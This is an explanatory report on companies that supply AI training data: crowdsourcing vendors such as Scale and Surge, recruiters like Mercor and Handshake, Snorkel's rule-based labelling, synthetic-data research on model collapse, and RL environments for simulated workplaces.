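Alexandr Wang and Lucy Guo founded Scale in 2016, twenty years after Appen started, and looked for a different kind of customer. As a student at MIT, Wang had put a camera in a fridge to warn him when the milk was running low, but he didn't have enough data to train the system. He and Guo considered several ideas before settling on labels for self-driving cars, and they demonstrated their product by carrying a laptop from booth to booth at a computer vision conference.

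Sawhney and colleagues put Remotasks' workforce at 240,000 people in Kenya, the Philippines and Venezuela. For many jobs, software made the first attempt and people corrected it, so each worker could process more images. Scale also promised its larger customers, by contract, a certain level of quality, which an open marketplace could not do.

When spending shifted to chatbots, Scale set up a second platform, Outlier, for work on language models. Scale could reuse its methods for dividing and checking work, but it needed workers with more expertise. It struggled to find enough of them, which is why it asked Mercor for engineers.

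The move still paid off, although Scale missed its revenue target for 2024. It had told prospective investors to expect more than $1 billion and brought in about $870 million, according to documents described in The Information's *Scale AI Missed Revenue and Profit Targets Ahead of Share Sale*. Existing investors were nevertheless preparing to buy more shares at a price that valued Scale at about $25 billion, up about 80% in a year. Meta bought 49% of the company in June 2025, and several of Scale's biggest customers then left.

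### Surge AI and the selective crowd

Surge had passed Scale by then. Its revenue for 2024 was $1.2 billion, and it had 250 employees, about a quarter as many as Scale. Both companies' revenue figures are probably gross, since both sell finished work and pay their contractors from customers' payments.

Edwin Chen worked on content moderation and recommendations at Google, Facebook and Twitter for a decade, and kept running into badly labeled data. In 2020 he founded Surge with "a couple million" dollars of his own savings. According to Contrary Research, Surge was profitable almost from the start, signed OpenAI as a customer in 2021 and Anthropic in 2022, and has never taken outside investment.

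Workers join Surge through a subsidiary called DataAnnotation, whose website doesn't mention Surge. Applicants take tests that resemble the real work. Surge then monitors those who pass, using hidden quizzes, human reviewers and software that tracks their performance. The crowd has more than a million people in 50 countries, so much of the selection probably happens when Surge decides who gets which task.

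Surge charges from 1.5 to 10 times as much as its competitors. The voting example helps explain why customers might pay this. If one careful person labels 94% of the photographs correctly, a buyer could pay that person 25 cents per photograph and do as well as by paying five people 5 cents each. Paying ten times as much makes sense mainly when voting can't help, either because most workers in a cheaper crowd would make the same mistake or because the job is to write something.

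Chen's company, Surge, pitches its work to the scientists who will use the data, hoping they will notice the difference in quality. A two-hour call with a Google researcher led to a contract that grew to more than $100 million a year, and Meta spent $150 million with Surge in 2024. Two customers of that size would account for about a fifth of Surge's revenue that year, so it shares some of Appen's dependence on a few large customers. Cohere, an early customer, moved its data work in-house in 2023, and OpenAI dropped Surge in 2025.

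Surge has published no revenue figure since the one for 2024. Mercor reached $2 billion in gross annualised revenue in mid-2026, so Surge may no longer be the largest vendor. Surge was in talks to raise up to $1 billion in July 2025, and Forbes estimated its value at $24 billion that September. By August 2026 it had not announced a deal.

### What crowds do well and badly

Crowdsourcing is still a good way to buy large volumes of simple judgements, and it is hard to replace for work that spans many languages. A lab that wants its model to sound natural in a hundred languages needs a few native speakers of each, and a company like Appen has already recruited them. Ordinary people are also better than specialists at judging questions of taste, such as whether a reply sounds rude.

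Crowds are much worse at long tasks. Suppose a vendor gave each clause of the café owner's lease to a different worker. One would report that she can leave after two years, and another that overdue rent suspends her right to do so, but nobody would see that the second clause cancels the advice based on the first. The vendor could instead have three lawyers each spend ten hours writing a rubric for the whole lease. That would triple the cost and produce three different rubrics, with no simple way to vote between them. Crowds also struggle with tasks that need rare expertise, since asking more people doesn't help if none of them knows the answer.

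These companies have responded by looking for new products and customers. The Information's *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* describes vendors turning to other countries and to consulting for large companies to make up for labs' occasional cuts to their data budgets. In early 2026, Appen completed a robotics pilot and won its first deals with two developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots (Appen, 2026). Its Chinese business also sells ready-made datasets, which have higher margins than custom work.

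Surge has gone furthest towards long tasks. By September 2025 it had set up a group to build RL environments, and a year later it was marketing them as its biggest product. Contrary Research warns that success in labelling doesn't automatically carry over to RL environments, because they are software. Surge is still trying to use its workforce, by having specialists fill a simulated workplace with people, documents and problems drawn from their own experience.

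## How did recruiting companies become suppliers of training data?

A recruiting company makes money by knowing who wants work, judging who is good at it, and adding a margin to their pay. Around 2024, labs began asking for professionals in large numbers, and finding those people became the hard part of making training data. Scale turned to Mercor for its 1,200 engineers. Mercor had no experience producing data, but it had already interviewed thousands of engineers and had a way to pay them abroad.

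### Four recruiters that changed trades

Brendan Foody, Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha founded Mercor in January 2023, when they were 19-year-old students. At a hackathon in São Paulo, Foody had realised that they could match American startups with skilled engineers abroad. Their first client paid $500 a week for a developer, of which Mercor kept roughly 30%, according to Contrary Research. They made the matches by hand, using WhatsApp and Google Sheets, until they built an AI interviewer in mid-2023.

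That August the founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked to meet them. According to Quinn's *Organizing human intelligence to power the AI economy*, a profile published by Mercor's investor Felicis, xAI wasn't ready to buy human data, but the meeting convinced the students that labs would soon buy it. Scale's order for engineers arrived a few months later. When the engineers complained to Mercor about missed pay and a badly run platform, Foody and Hiremath decided to sell directly to AI developers. Within a couple of months they had a frontier lab as a customer.

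Garrett Lord founded Handshake in 2014, and more than a thousand college career centres pay for access to its job site. Handshake often has records of where its members went to college, what they studied and where they went to work. In 2024 data vendors came to Handshake looking for experts, and early in 2025 Lord started a separate business, Handshake AI, to sell training data itself. Handshake AI started with a pool of experts that included 500,000 people with doctorates. In August 2026 Lord said that 89% of the experts on the previous month's projects had come from Handshake's own network, according to Huxiu's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026).

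Turing, founded in 2018, used automated tests to place remote software engineers with companies. In 2022 OpenAI approached it for help training models to write code, which Turing's engineers were well suited to provide. By March 2025 Turing had more than 3 million registered developers and annualised revenue of about $300 million.

micro1 began in 2022 with much the same idea as Mercor, an AI recruiter that interviewed software engineers. Its founder, Ali Ansari, noticed that data companies were among the customers, and micro1 began selling training data too. Contrary Research gives the name of micro1's AI interviewer as Zara. In *Feeding the machine*, Labelbox's interviewer has the same name, perhaps because Labelbox was one of those customers.

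In three of these four cases, the recruiter learned of the demand when data vendors that were short of experts asked it for help and tried to hire its people. The recruiter also learned from these requests how much labs would pay.

Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale in June 2025 then sent several of Scale's customers in search of new suppliers. Handshake's demand tripled overnight. Hiremath observed that startups rarely see their biggest competitor "torpedoed overnight". Three of the four recruiters were still small at the start of that year, as their annualised revenue shows:

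| Company | Early 2025 | Around the end of 2025 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $75 million (February) | $500 million (September) | $2 billion (June 2026) |
| Handshake, AI business only | $5–10 million (about April) | $550 million (January 2026) | about $1 billion (August 2026) |
| micro1 | $7 million (January) | $125 million (December) | $1 billion (October 2026) |

Mercor's last two figures come from the company itself. Handshake's first two come from people who described its finances to The Information, and the third comes from Lord. The figures for Mercor and Handshake are gross, and those for micro1 probably are too. The last two for micro1 are estimates from Sacra's *micro1*, in which revenue doubles between August and October 2026. The estimate needs some caution because an undated page on micro1's site, *Ali Ansari*, gives only "exceeding $200M". Handshake's growth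 is also hard to follow because, according to *Feeding the machine*, it passed $150 million in November 2025, only two months before the $550 million figure. One of those numbers may be net.

Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and hopes to win more Chinese developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

### Filling an order for 200 tax accountants

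Suppose a lab asks for 200 American tax accountants to start within a week. They will write difficult questions about partnership tax, each with a reference answer and a rubric.

The recruiter starts with people it has already screened. At Mercor, an accountant who passed an interview for one project doesn't have to repeat it for a similar one. Handshake can search its members by degree and employer and invite those who fit. If too few reply, the recruiter has to advertise. Mercor also pays referral bonuses of several hundred dollars, and some people have promoted the company so aggressively that several Reddit forums have banned any mention of it.

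New applicants to Mercor then have a video interview of about 20 minutes with an AI voice agent. The agent bases its questions on the applicant's résumé. If an accountant mentions partnership returns, for example, it might ask how a partner can deduct a loss, and then what changes if the partner has lent the business money. Applicants can retake the interview up to three times, which is fairer to nervous people but also lets weak candidates practise.

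Automating interviews can save a recruiter weeks of work. Suppose a recruiter needs 200 workers, and half the applicants pass the interview, 80% of those pass a trial task, and 80% of those complete the paperwork and turn up. The recruiter then needs 200 / (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 625 interviews. At 20 minutes each, they would take one human interviewer 208 hours, or more than five working weeks, while an AI agent can do them all in one night.

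Software that interviews hundreds of strangers also attracts cheats, who can read out a chatbot's answers. Mercor (2026) reports that its fraud team now builds tests that teach an AI agent to help spot cheats, instead of catching them by hand.

An accountant who talks well about tax in an interview may not be able to write a rubric, so some of Mercor's projects require a written exercise in which applicants use a rubric to analyse a model's answer. Amber Bass, a corporate lawyer, found micro1's advertisements while looking for AI suppliers for her own firm. She told AdExchanger that an AI agent tested her and that she reviews models' answers about contracts.

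Candidates who pass go through identity and background checks, set up payment, and sign an agreement in which they promise confidentiality and give up their rights to the work. They often have to install monitoring software too. If all goes well, 200 accountants are reading instructions in a Slack channel by the following Monday.

The lab takes the first batch and pauses the project to see how the data affects its model. If the model now handles ordinary partnerships well, the lab may need only accountants who know about foreign partners. The recruiter might then keep 40 people and remove the other 160. Dzieza found this pattern across the industry. Recruiters can hire too many people at little cost, and a surplus means somebody is always ready when work arrives. Heidi Hagberg, a Mercor spokesperson, told Dzieza that many complaints came from people who expected project work to be like a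 full-time job.

An accountant may also run out of questions that the model gets wrong. A linguist whom Dzieza interviewed had written three or four rubrics a week for a year, each built around such a question. By late 2025 the model could find the right papers on even obscure theories and languages, and he struggled to write even one rubric a week. The project ended, and five months later he was still out of work.

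### Why labs hire former employees

Foody argues that companies won't share how they work, so labs hire their former employees. A bank has good reasons to refuse, because its files contain clients' secrets and a model trained on them could offer the bank's services to any subscriber. Former bankers have less reason to keep quiet. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) repeated a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was using former investment bankers to teach its models the work of junior Wall Street staff.

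Some companies do share, however. Ooak, a startup based in Paris, licenses corporate data and builds simulated offices for AI developers. It says its annualised revenue has passed $100 million (Shao, 2026, *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue*), though that is only about a twentieth of the figure Mercor reported in June. Mercor buys company records too. The argument holds better for banks and law firms, which owe their clients secrecy, than for companies whose old emails contain nothing embarrassing.

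Former employees who train models may give away trade secrets. The law generally lets people take their skills to a new job, but not confidential information that gives their old employer an advantage. For example, an accountant can teach a model how partnership tax works, but generally can't share her old firm's private list of the deductions that inspectors tend to challenge. The risk is greater with people who work for Mercor while keeping their regular jobs, because they still have access to their employer's files.

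Mercor replied that the knowledge in people's heads belongs to them and that the company tells contractors not to upload documents from other workplaces, TechCrunch reported. But Foody conceded at a conference in late 2025 that trade secrets could leak, given how much work contractors submit, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*.

The reply is reasonable for general skill, and a ban on uploads should stop some careless copying, but the reply doesn't deal with what people remember from earlier jobs. If a lab asks an accountant to list everything a good tax memo must cover, she may well write down her old firm's checklist without opening a single file. She may not know which items are unusual. The agreement she signs doesn't settle the matter either, since she can't sign over rights that belong to her former employer.

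Leaks of this kind would also be hard to trace, because contractors often don't know which lab they are working for and their contracts forbid them to describe the work in any detail. An employer who suspected a leak would struggle to find out who had bought the rubric. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, lists the future of institutional knowledge among the questions this hiring raises. A company can sue over a stolen document, but it has little recourse if its working habits are gradually built into every chatbot.

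Mercor now wants these companies as customers. It offers to test AI agents against a company's own procedures. Foody writes of Mercor's work for labs and for other businesses that "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other." Foody presumably means methods, not clients' files, but a bank that refused to give its data to a lab might still want a contract that forbids Mercor from sharing its files.

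### What labs gain and give up

Labs mainly gain fast access to rare skills, but their costs rise with every hour of work. If the 200 accountants each work 20 hours a week at $85 an hour, Mercor's average rate in October 2025, their pay comes to $340,000 a week before Mercor adds its margin. The second thousand rubrics cost about as much as the first. A vendor that sells one finished dataset to five labs pays the people who wrote it only once, and can charge each lab less.

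A lab that buys hours of work also has less assurance that the finished data is good. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reports that companies such as Mercor and Turing pitch themselves as a kind of Uber for AI-training talent. But training data is harder to check than a ride, and a lab may need weeks to discover that a rubric rewards the wrong answer. Edwin Chen of Surge dismisses most of his competitors as "body shops" that supply people without caring enough about the work those people produce.

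Foody responds to this kind of criticism by saying that the people matter most. He says that the best 10 to 20% of contributors account for most of the improvement in a model, so the job is to find and keep them. This is plausible for difficult work, where one excellent rubric can be more useful than ten mediocre ones. But a 20-minute interview is unlikely to identify these people. Mercor has to see contributors' work first, so it needs the same kind of quality control that Surge sells.

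Keeping experts is also difficult, because they can join several platforms. Dzieza describes Mercor's contractors signing up with Handshake, micro1 and Labelbox's expert network while they wait for their next project. A vendor's advertised network is a list of people it can contact, so the same accountant may appear in four of them. Mercor advertises more than five million experts, but in early 2026 it said that about 30,000, or 0.6%, worked on its platform each week.

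A vendor's records of past work are harder to copy. Mercor knows which accountants wrote rubrics that passed review, and uses such information to match people to later projects. The accountants can't easily take that reputation elsewhere, because their confidentiality agreements stop them from describing what they did. Handshake also has years of data on its users' education and careers, although a physicist with a Handshake profile can still work for Mercor.

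### From finding people to running the work

All four companies now sell more than access to people, so they need staff to write instructions, manage projects and check results. Recruiters had few such staff. When Mercor reached $50 million in annualised revenue, it had 30 full-time employees in the United States and 20 contractors in India. Handshake AI grew from three people to 150 in five months of 2025.

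Mercor's account managers have also become advisers. In a March 2026 post, Mercor (2026) quotes one who leads a team of more than 20, handles accounts worth over $100 million a year each, and helps labs decide what data to collect. However, lawyers, designers and writers who worked for the company as contractors complained to Dzieza about inexperienced supervisors who gave contradictory instructions. A television producer said workers who asked for guidance got a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes, with the words "Use your judgment".

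The recruiters have bought some of the technical skill they lacked. Mercor acquired Sepal AI, a small data research company, in February 2026. In July it agreed to buy Deeptune, a company that copies office software for RL environments and that Foody had personally invested in (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). Mercor's *Frontier data for frontier AI* now advertises benchmarks and evaluation environments alongside datasets. Turing has also moved into RL environments, including some for work other than programming.

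Recruiting remains useful for this newer work. Lord gives the example of a lab whose model can't handle a job in the oil industry. Handshake finds a petroleum engineer who has done the job and asks which files and programs she opens and when she has to use her judgement. Its staff then rebuild those tools and write tasks that the model fails now but could learn to do. Handshake has to ask petroleum engineers about their work because, unlike programmers, they have not left an enormous public record of it on sites such as GitHub.

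Handshake has also begun to automate part of its experts' work. It bought Cleanlab, founded by a team from MIT, in early 2026, and in May released a grader named Gandalf. Most AI graders check only a model's final answer, but Gandalf works inside the simulated workplace and can open the files the model has changed. In Handshake's own test, Gandalf's cheapest version scored 0.633 on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed cases and has a maximum of 1. The best alternative scored 0.604 and cost about $422 to run, compared with $42 for Gandalf. A grader with a score of 0.633 still makes many mistakes, so Handshake will need its accountants and engineers for some time.

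## What do labelling-software and synthetic-data companies sell?

A recruiter needs more hours of expert work for every new batch of rubrics. Snorkel AI, Labelbox and the synthetic-data companies began by trying to get more data from each hour. Snorkel wrote software that applies an expert's rules of thumb to thousands of documents, Labelbox made a tool for labelling by hand, and the synthetic-data companies have models write the examples.

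### Labelling by rule

Alex Ratner developed Snorkel's method as a doctoral student at Stanford with Christopher Ré, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Spin-Out Snorkel AI Solves a Major Data Problem* (2020). With the method, which they and others set out in *Data Programming* (2016), an expert writes rules for labelling documents instead of labelling each one.

Suppose a property company wants to sort 50,000 leases by whether the tenant can leave early. A lawyer might write one rule that looks for the heading "Break clause", another that looks for the phrase "the tenant may terminate", and a third based on the assumption that leases over ten years usually let the tenant leave early. Each rule is a short program that returns yes or no, or no answer if it doesn't apply. If the company later changes its definition of leaving early, the lawyer can edit the rules and run them again, whereas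 people labelling by hand would have to reread the leases.

The rules don't have to be very accurate, because a majority vote corrects some of their mistakes, as it does with crowd workers. If each of the three rules is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority answer is right 78.4% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3).

This gain shrinks when the rules make the same mistakes. If the heading and phrase rules always give the same answer, they decide every vote, and the result is right only 70% of the time. A majority vote can even be less accurate than a single rule. Suppose that whenever any rule is wrong, exactly two are wrong, with the mistakes spread evenly among the rules. Two rules are then wrong together on 45% of the leases, and the majority is right on only 55%.

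A simple majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single rule. If the heading rule is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the majority is right only 79.2% of the time. Snorkel therefore estimates each rule's accuracy and gives the more accurate rules more weight. It makes these estimates from how often the rules agree, without knowing any of the correct answers.

Define a rule's edge as the share of leases it gets right minus the share it gets wrong. The heading rule's edge is 0.8 and the edge of each weaker rule is 0.2. If the rules make unrelated mistakes, the share of leases on which two rules agree, minus the share on which they disagree, equals the product of their edges. The heading rule agrees with each weaker rule on 58% of the leases, a difference of 0.16. The weaker rules agree with each other on 52%, a difference of 0.04. From these differences alone, the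 software can calculate that

heading rule's edge = √(0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04) = 0.8,

which corresponds to 90% accuracy. Snorkel fits a statistical model to all the rules at once instead of solving this equation, but it uses the same kind of information.

Snorkel then gives each lease a probability of yes. If the heading rule returns yes and the other two return no, the odds of yes are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1, assuming the two answers are equally common overall. Snorkel labels the lease 80% yes and uses many such labels to train a separate model, which can learn patterns that none of the rules covers. The 2017 paper *Snorkel*, by Ratner, Bach and colleagues, describes a medical paper that reported muscle weakness after a dose of magnesium. None of the 33 rules returned an answer for it, but the trained model correctly identified magnesium as the cause.

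Ratner and colleagues also found that experts built models 2.8 times faster by writing rules than by labelling by hand, and that these models performed 45.5% better on average than those built from seven hours of hand labelling. On four public datasets, models trained with Snorkel performed within an average of 3.6% of models trained on large hand-labelled sets. Weighting the rules helped less than one might expect from the theory, making labels between 0.1 and 7 percentage points more accurate than a simple majority vote in five applications.

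The weights can be badly wrong, however, when rules share mistakes. Ratner and colleagues give an extreme example with ten rules, five of which always agree with each other and are right half the time. The other five make unrelated mistakes and are right 99% of the time. A model that assumes all ten are independent estimates that the five identical rules are 100% accurate and the good ones only 50%. Snorkel therefore looks for rules that depend on each other before it sets the weights.

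### From software to finished datasets

Investors valued Snorkel at $1 billion in August 2021 (Vanian, 2021, *This hot startup is now valued at $1 billion*). By May 2025 it had worked with seven of the ten largest American banks. Yet its annualised revenue was only about $20 million in September 2025, according to *AI淘金熱！訓練數據需求引爆，Snorkel AI估值飆升至35億美元* (張, 2026).

*Can Large Language Models Design Accurate Label Functions?* (2023) notes that writing labelling rules takes a lot of human effort. A language model can now sort many of the leases from a one-sentence instruction. Rules also work best when the answer comes from a short list, whereas labs were increasingly buying worked answers and rubrics. Researchers are still developing the method, however. *DALL* (2026) combines rules with language models and active learning, in which software picks the examples that a person should label next.

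Snorkel launched a service selling finished data in May 2025, according to Snorkel AI's *Building the data development platform for specialized AI* (2025). It offered custom datasets for programming, specialist knowledge and tasks in which a model uses several tools. Snorkel said its labelling technology let it deliver data faster and control the mix of subjects more precisely. Experts now design the scenarios and grading criteria, while thousands of specialised models do much of the quality checking, according to 中财网's *AI训练数据需求井喷 Snorkel AI估值3倍飙升至35亿美元* (2026). This resembles the original method because an expert still writes down a judgement once and software applies it many times.

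Even with the software, human review and labelling make up 40 to 50% of Snorkel's data work, according to notes for an interview with Ratner on the podcast Chain of Thought.

Deutscher reported that Snorkel's annualised revenue passed $375 million in September 2026, and that Ratner said the company had grown more than 18-fold since launching the data service. That growth is consistent with the $20 million figure from a year earlier. The $375 million is Snorkel's own number and is probably gross.

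Snorkel AI (2026) announced on 22 September that it had raised $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion. Its valuation had risen less than threefold from $1.3 billion in May 2025, even though revenue had grown much faster. Investors may expect data sales to be less profitable than software, or worry that a few labs could stop buying. 張 reports that Snorkel told investors it expected to make a profit in 2026. Snorkel still maintains its older product, Snorkel Flow, and the *User Guide for Snorkel Flow 26.1* (Snorkel AI, 2026) runs to 201 pages.

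Labelbox, which began with a different kind of software, made a similar move. Its tool shows a person an image or a text, records the label and passes it to a reviewer. Free programs such as Label Studio do much of the same work, so it is hard to charge much for the tool alone. By June 2025 Labelbox had added a network of more than 10,000 expert labellers, according to AIM Research's *Snorkel AI Bet on Expert Data, But Can They Keep Up?*. Labelbox (2026) announced in October that it had raised more than $100 million, and described itself as a platform for reinforcement learning and for AI agents it manages for other companies.

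### Making synthetic data

Synthetic data is training data made by a model or program rather than a person. It attracts interest partly because human writing is limited. The research group Epoch AI expects developers to use up good public text between 2026 and 2032, according to 張.

Suppose a vendor wants 10,000 problems like the café owner's lease. It might start with 200 examples written by lawyers. A program then varies the facts, such as the start date, the notice period, the kind of business and whether the tenant owes rent. A language model writes a lease and a question to fit each set of facts. Because the program generated the facts, it can also calculate the correct deadline, so the vendor doesn't have to rely on the model's legal advice.

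The vendor then checks the leases. A second model might extract the dates from each finished lease, and the vendor would discard any lease where these differ from the dates the program chose. Lawyers would read a sample to catch problems the programs miss, such as a clause no landlord would sign. The vendor also removes near-duplicates, because a model learns little more from 500 leases that differ only in the tenant's name than from one. The lab mixes what remains with real leases so that its model also learns to handle bad scans, odd wording and contradictory clauses. Labs can also get synthetic data from RL environments by saving a model's successful attempts as demonstrations.

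An early experiment shows why checking matters. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) started with 175 tasks written by people and had GPT-3 invent more, discarding any that were too similar to an existing one, until there were about 52,000 instructions. Training GPT-3 on the generated examples raised its score on a public test of following instructions by 33 points. But when an expert checked 200 of the examples, only 54% were valid in every part. Most of the instructions made sense, and errors were most common in the answers.

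### Does training on model output make models worse?

A model trained only on another model's output can lose rare knowledge. Suppose one lease in 1,000 has an unusual clause, and a model that reproduces this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 leases. The chance that none of them has the clause is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A model trained only on those leases may therefore never learn the clause or pass it on to models trained on its output.

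In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a new training set, trained the next model on that set, and so on. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. When the researchers kept 10% of the original articles in each round, the models got only slightly worse.

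Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data in each round with adding new data to it. They worked out the difference exactly for linear regression, a simple method of fitting a line to data. If the error after one round is E, replacing the data raises it to 10E after ten rounds. If the data accumulates, the error is

E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100) = 1.55E,

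and it never exceeds about 1.64E, however many rounds follow. Experiments with small language models trained on children's stories showed the same pattern. The models got steadily worse when synthetic stories replaced the real ones, but not when the researchers kept everything.

If a developer keeps all the data, each round of training uses more of it and costs more. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) let the data accumulate but trained each new model on a sample of fixed size. The models got worse slowly instead of breaking down. A developer with a limited budget therefore has to not only store the original data but also make sure that each new model is trained on enough of it.

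*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports a more pessimistic result. In its mathematical model, even 1% synthetic data can eventually stop a model from improving as the training set grows, because the synthetic examples contain a consistent error that adding more data in the same proportions doesn't remove. This is a good reason to check synthetic data, but the result describes a simplified form of learning in which nobody filters out the bad examples.

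*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) is the largest test of synthetic pre-training data that resembles how labs work. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models to compare ordinary web text with web pages that a model had reworded and textbooks that a model had written. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third reworded pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same performance 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on reworded pages alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on the textbooks alone produced noticeably worse models on many subjects.

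These models went through only one round of training on synthetic text, so the experiment can't rule out a slow decline over many rounds. Still, it suggests that a buyer should worry more about how a vendor made its data than about whether a model wrote it, because a model that rewords a page keeps the human author's facts, while a model that writes a textbook has to supply the facts itself.

### Invented records and selected data

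Gretel is also a synthetic-data company, but its main product solves a privacy problem. A hospital, for example, might want outside researchers to study its patients' records but be unable to share them. Gretel's software learns the patterns in the records and generates invented patients with similar combinations of age, illness and treatment. The chipmaker Nvidia bought Gretel in March 2025. Wired reported that the price exceeded Gretel's previous valuation of $320 million.

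Synthetic records can still reveal a real patient's data if the generator has memorised it. Gretel also offered a stronger protection, differential privacy. In its basic form, it guarantees that including one patient's record changes the probability of any given output by a factor of at most e^ε, where the hospital chooses ε. If ε is 0.1, the probability can rise by at most 11%, and if ε is 1, it can become up to 2.7 times as large. A smaller ε means adding more random noise during training, which tends to obscure rare diseases first. Heavily protected records are therefore a poor substitute for real ones if a lab wants its model to recognise rare diseases.

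DatologyAI, which investors valued at $1 billion in December 2026, works mainly on data its customers already have. Before training, its software removes duplicates, filters out poor material and adjusts the balance of subjects. Ari Morcos, a co-founder, had worked on such methods at Meta. In *SemDeDup* (2023), Abbas, Morcos and colleagues removed half of a large collection of captioned images by finding pictures with nearly the same meaning. Models trained on the remaining half performed almost as well and took about half as long to train.

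Selection can greatly reduce the computing needed to train a model, although the model still can't learn anything that isn't in the collection. If a training run would cost $10 million and good selection halves the data needed, the customer saves $5 million. The largest labs would save the most, so they also have the strongest reason to employ their own specialists.

DatologyAI also makes synthetic text. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), its researchers used a model to reword selected web pages into more useful forms. Models trained on the result reached the same performance up to 7.7 times faster than models trained on ordinary web text. They also scored an average of 2.6 percentage points higher across 14 tests than models trained on a rival synthetic set from Nvidia. DatologyAI chose the comparisons, but the speed-up is broadly similar to the one Kang and colleagues found.

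### Why would a lab buy synthetic data?

A lab with the best models seems to have little reason to buy text that a weaker one wrote. It can generate its own for the cost of the computing, without telling an outsider what its model is bad at. But Kang and colleagues found that generators with more than about 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, didn't reliably produce better training text, so a small vendor could match a lab at rewording web pages. This doesn't help the vendor much, since the lab could do the same job cheaply with a small model of its own.

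An outside company has more to sell when it adds something the lab's model doesn't know. The 200 seed leases are valuable because lawyers wrote them, and the 10,000 variations mainly apply the lawyers' knowledge to more situations. The vendor might also have licensed private documents or found experts who can spot errors that a model would miss. 張 reports that Ratner expects every dataset labs use to involve people and need synthetic methods for the foreseeable future. Snorkel sells that combination, so Ratner has an interest in the prediction, but the amount of human review in Snorkel's own work supports it.

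Independent checking is another reason to buy from a vendor. If a lab uses the same model to write and grade the leases, the model may miss its own mistakes. A vendor can use models from several developers and have lawyers settle the disagreements. Such checking helps less with tasks that a program can grade, such as code with reliable tests, and labs can generate a lot of training material for those tasks themselves.

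Smaller developers and ordinary companies have more reason to buy synthetic data, because they often lack the staff to build and test a process for making it. A bank that wants a model to sort customer complaints may need synthetic examples only once.

Licence terms limit which models a vendor can use to generate data. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' output to develop competing models. Meta's early Llama licences had a similar rule, but since Llama 3.1 in July 2024 they have let developers train other models on Llama's output, provided that any such model they distribute has a name beginning with "Llama". DeepSeek's licence for R1 allows such training without the naming condition. A vendor that wrote leases with Claude and sold them to OpenAI for training could therefore break its contract with Anthropic. The buyer can ask for a record of which model wrote each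 example, but would struggle to verify it from the text alone. The buyer can avoid most of this problem by having the vendor generate the data with the buyer's own model.

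## What do the builders of simulated workplaces sell, and what does it cost?

The builders of simulated workplaces sell RL environments, which are copies of office software that a model can practise on, along with tasks and graders that score the model's attempts. The model produces most of the training data itself by attempting the tasks, but people still have to decide what it should try and how to tell whether it succeeded.

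### Inside a simulated spreadsheet

A lab that wants its model to get better at spreadsheets might buy a copy of Excel with a task about pivot tables. A pivot table is a summary the spreadsheet calculates from raw rows, such as the total revenue for each region. Barber and Denain give this example in their January 2026 Epoch AI study of this market.

The task has a fixed starting state, perhaps a workbook listing 4,000 sales with a date, region and amount for each. The instruction is to make a pivot table of revenue by region on a new sheet. The model can click on a cell, type, open a menu or save the file, and after each action it gets back a screenshot or a written description of the screen. When the model stops, the grader compares the saved workbook with a reference solution and gives a score of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The software then restores the original workbook so that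 the next attempt starts from the same state.

Because of this reset, the model can delete half the sales without harming anyone. The lab can also run many attempts at once. The builder often supplies the program in a container, which bundles it with everything it needs to run the same way on any machine, and the lab starts as many copies as it wants. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that the Chinese developer of the Kimi models can run more than 10,000 at a time.

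The company HUD sells tools for turning existing software into an environment. They place a small program between the model and the software, such as a spreadsheet. The program gives the model a list of permitted actions, carries out the ones the model chooses and returns the results. It also logs every step, and labs use such logs in later training.

The copied software is worth little on its own. Chakra's *rl environments are worthless* compares an environment to a test-preparation book, which is only as good as its practice questions, and argues that a bare copy of the food-delivery site DoorDash is useless to a lab. An empty spreadsheet would mostly teach a model where the menus are. The builder has to fill it with believable data, including the inconsistencies found in real offices, such as a region spelled two different ways. The builder then has to write the tasks, and one spreadsheet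 can support hundreds of them.

Programming environments often hold only one task each, because a code project with a known bug is cheap to set up and its own tests can serve as the grader. Kourabi and Patel describe a project, SWE-rebench, that makes such tasks automatically. It started with about 450,000 code changes proposed on the public site GitHub. A language model worked out how to install each project, and a program ran the project's tests before and after the change. The change became a task only if at least one test failed beforehand, every failing test passed afterwards and nothing else broke. After this and other filters, 21,336 tasks remained, less than 5% of the original changes. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub. Kourabi and Patel believe that some buyers now acquire defunct startups just to get private code for more tasks.

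Labs use environments mainly to train models, but can also use them for testing. An employee of one environment company told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumbered requests for testing by 10 or 20 to 1. A founder said that labs behind the leaders are more likely to save successful attempts as demonstrations, because large-scale RL is hard to run.

### Why a task must be neither too easy nor impossible

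In a common form of RL, the training program reinforces the choices made in attempts that score above average and discourages those made in attempts that score below it.

If 1 of 64 attempts at the pivot table succeeds, the average score is 1/64, or about 0.016, so the successful attempt gets +0.984 and each failure gets −0.016. Training then pushes the model strongly towards the one approach that worked. If all 64 attempts fail or all 64 succeed, every score equals the average, so every attempt gets 0 and the model learns nothing, although the lab has paid for all 64 runs.

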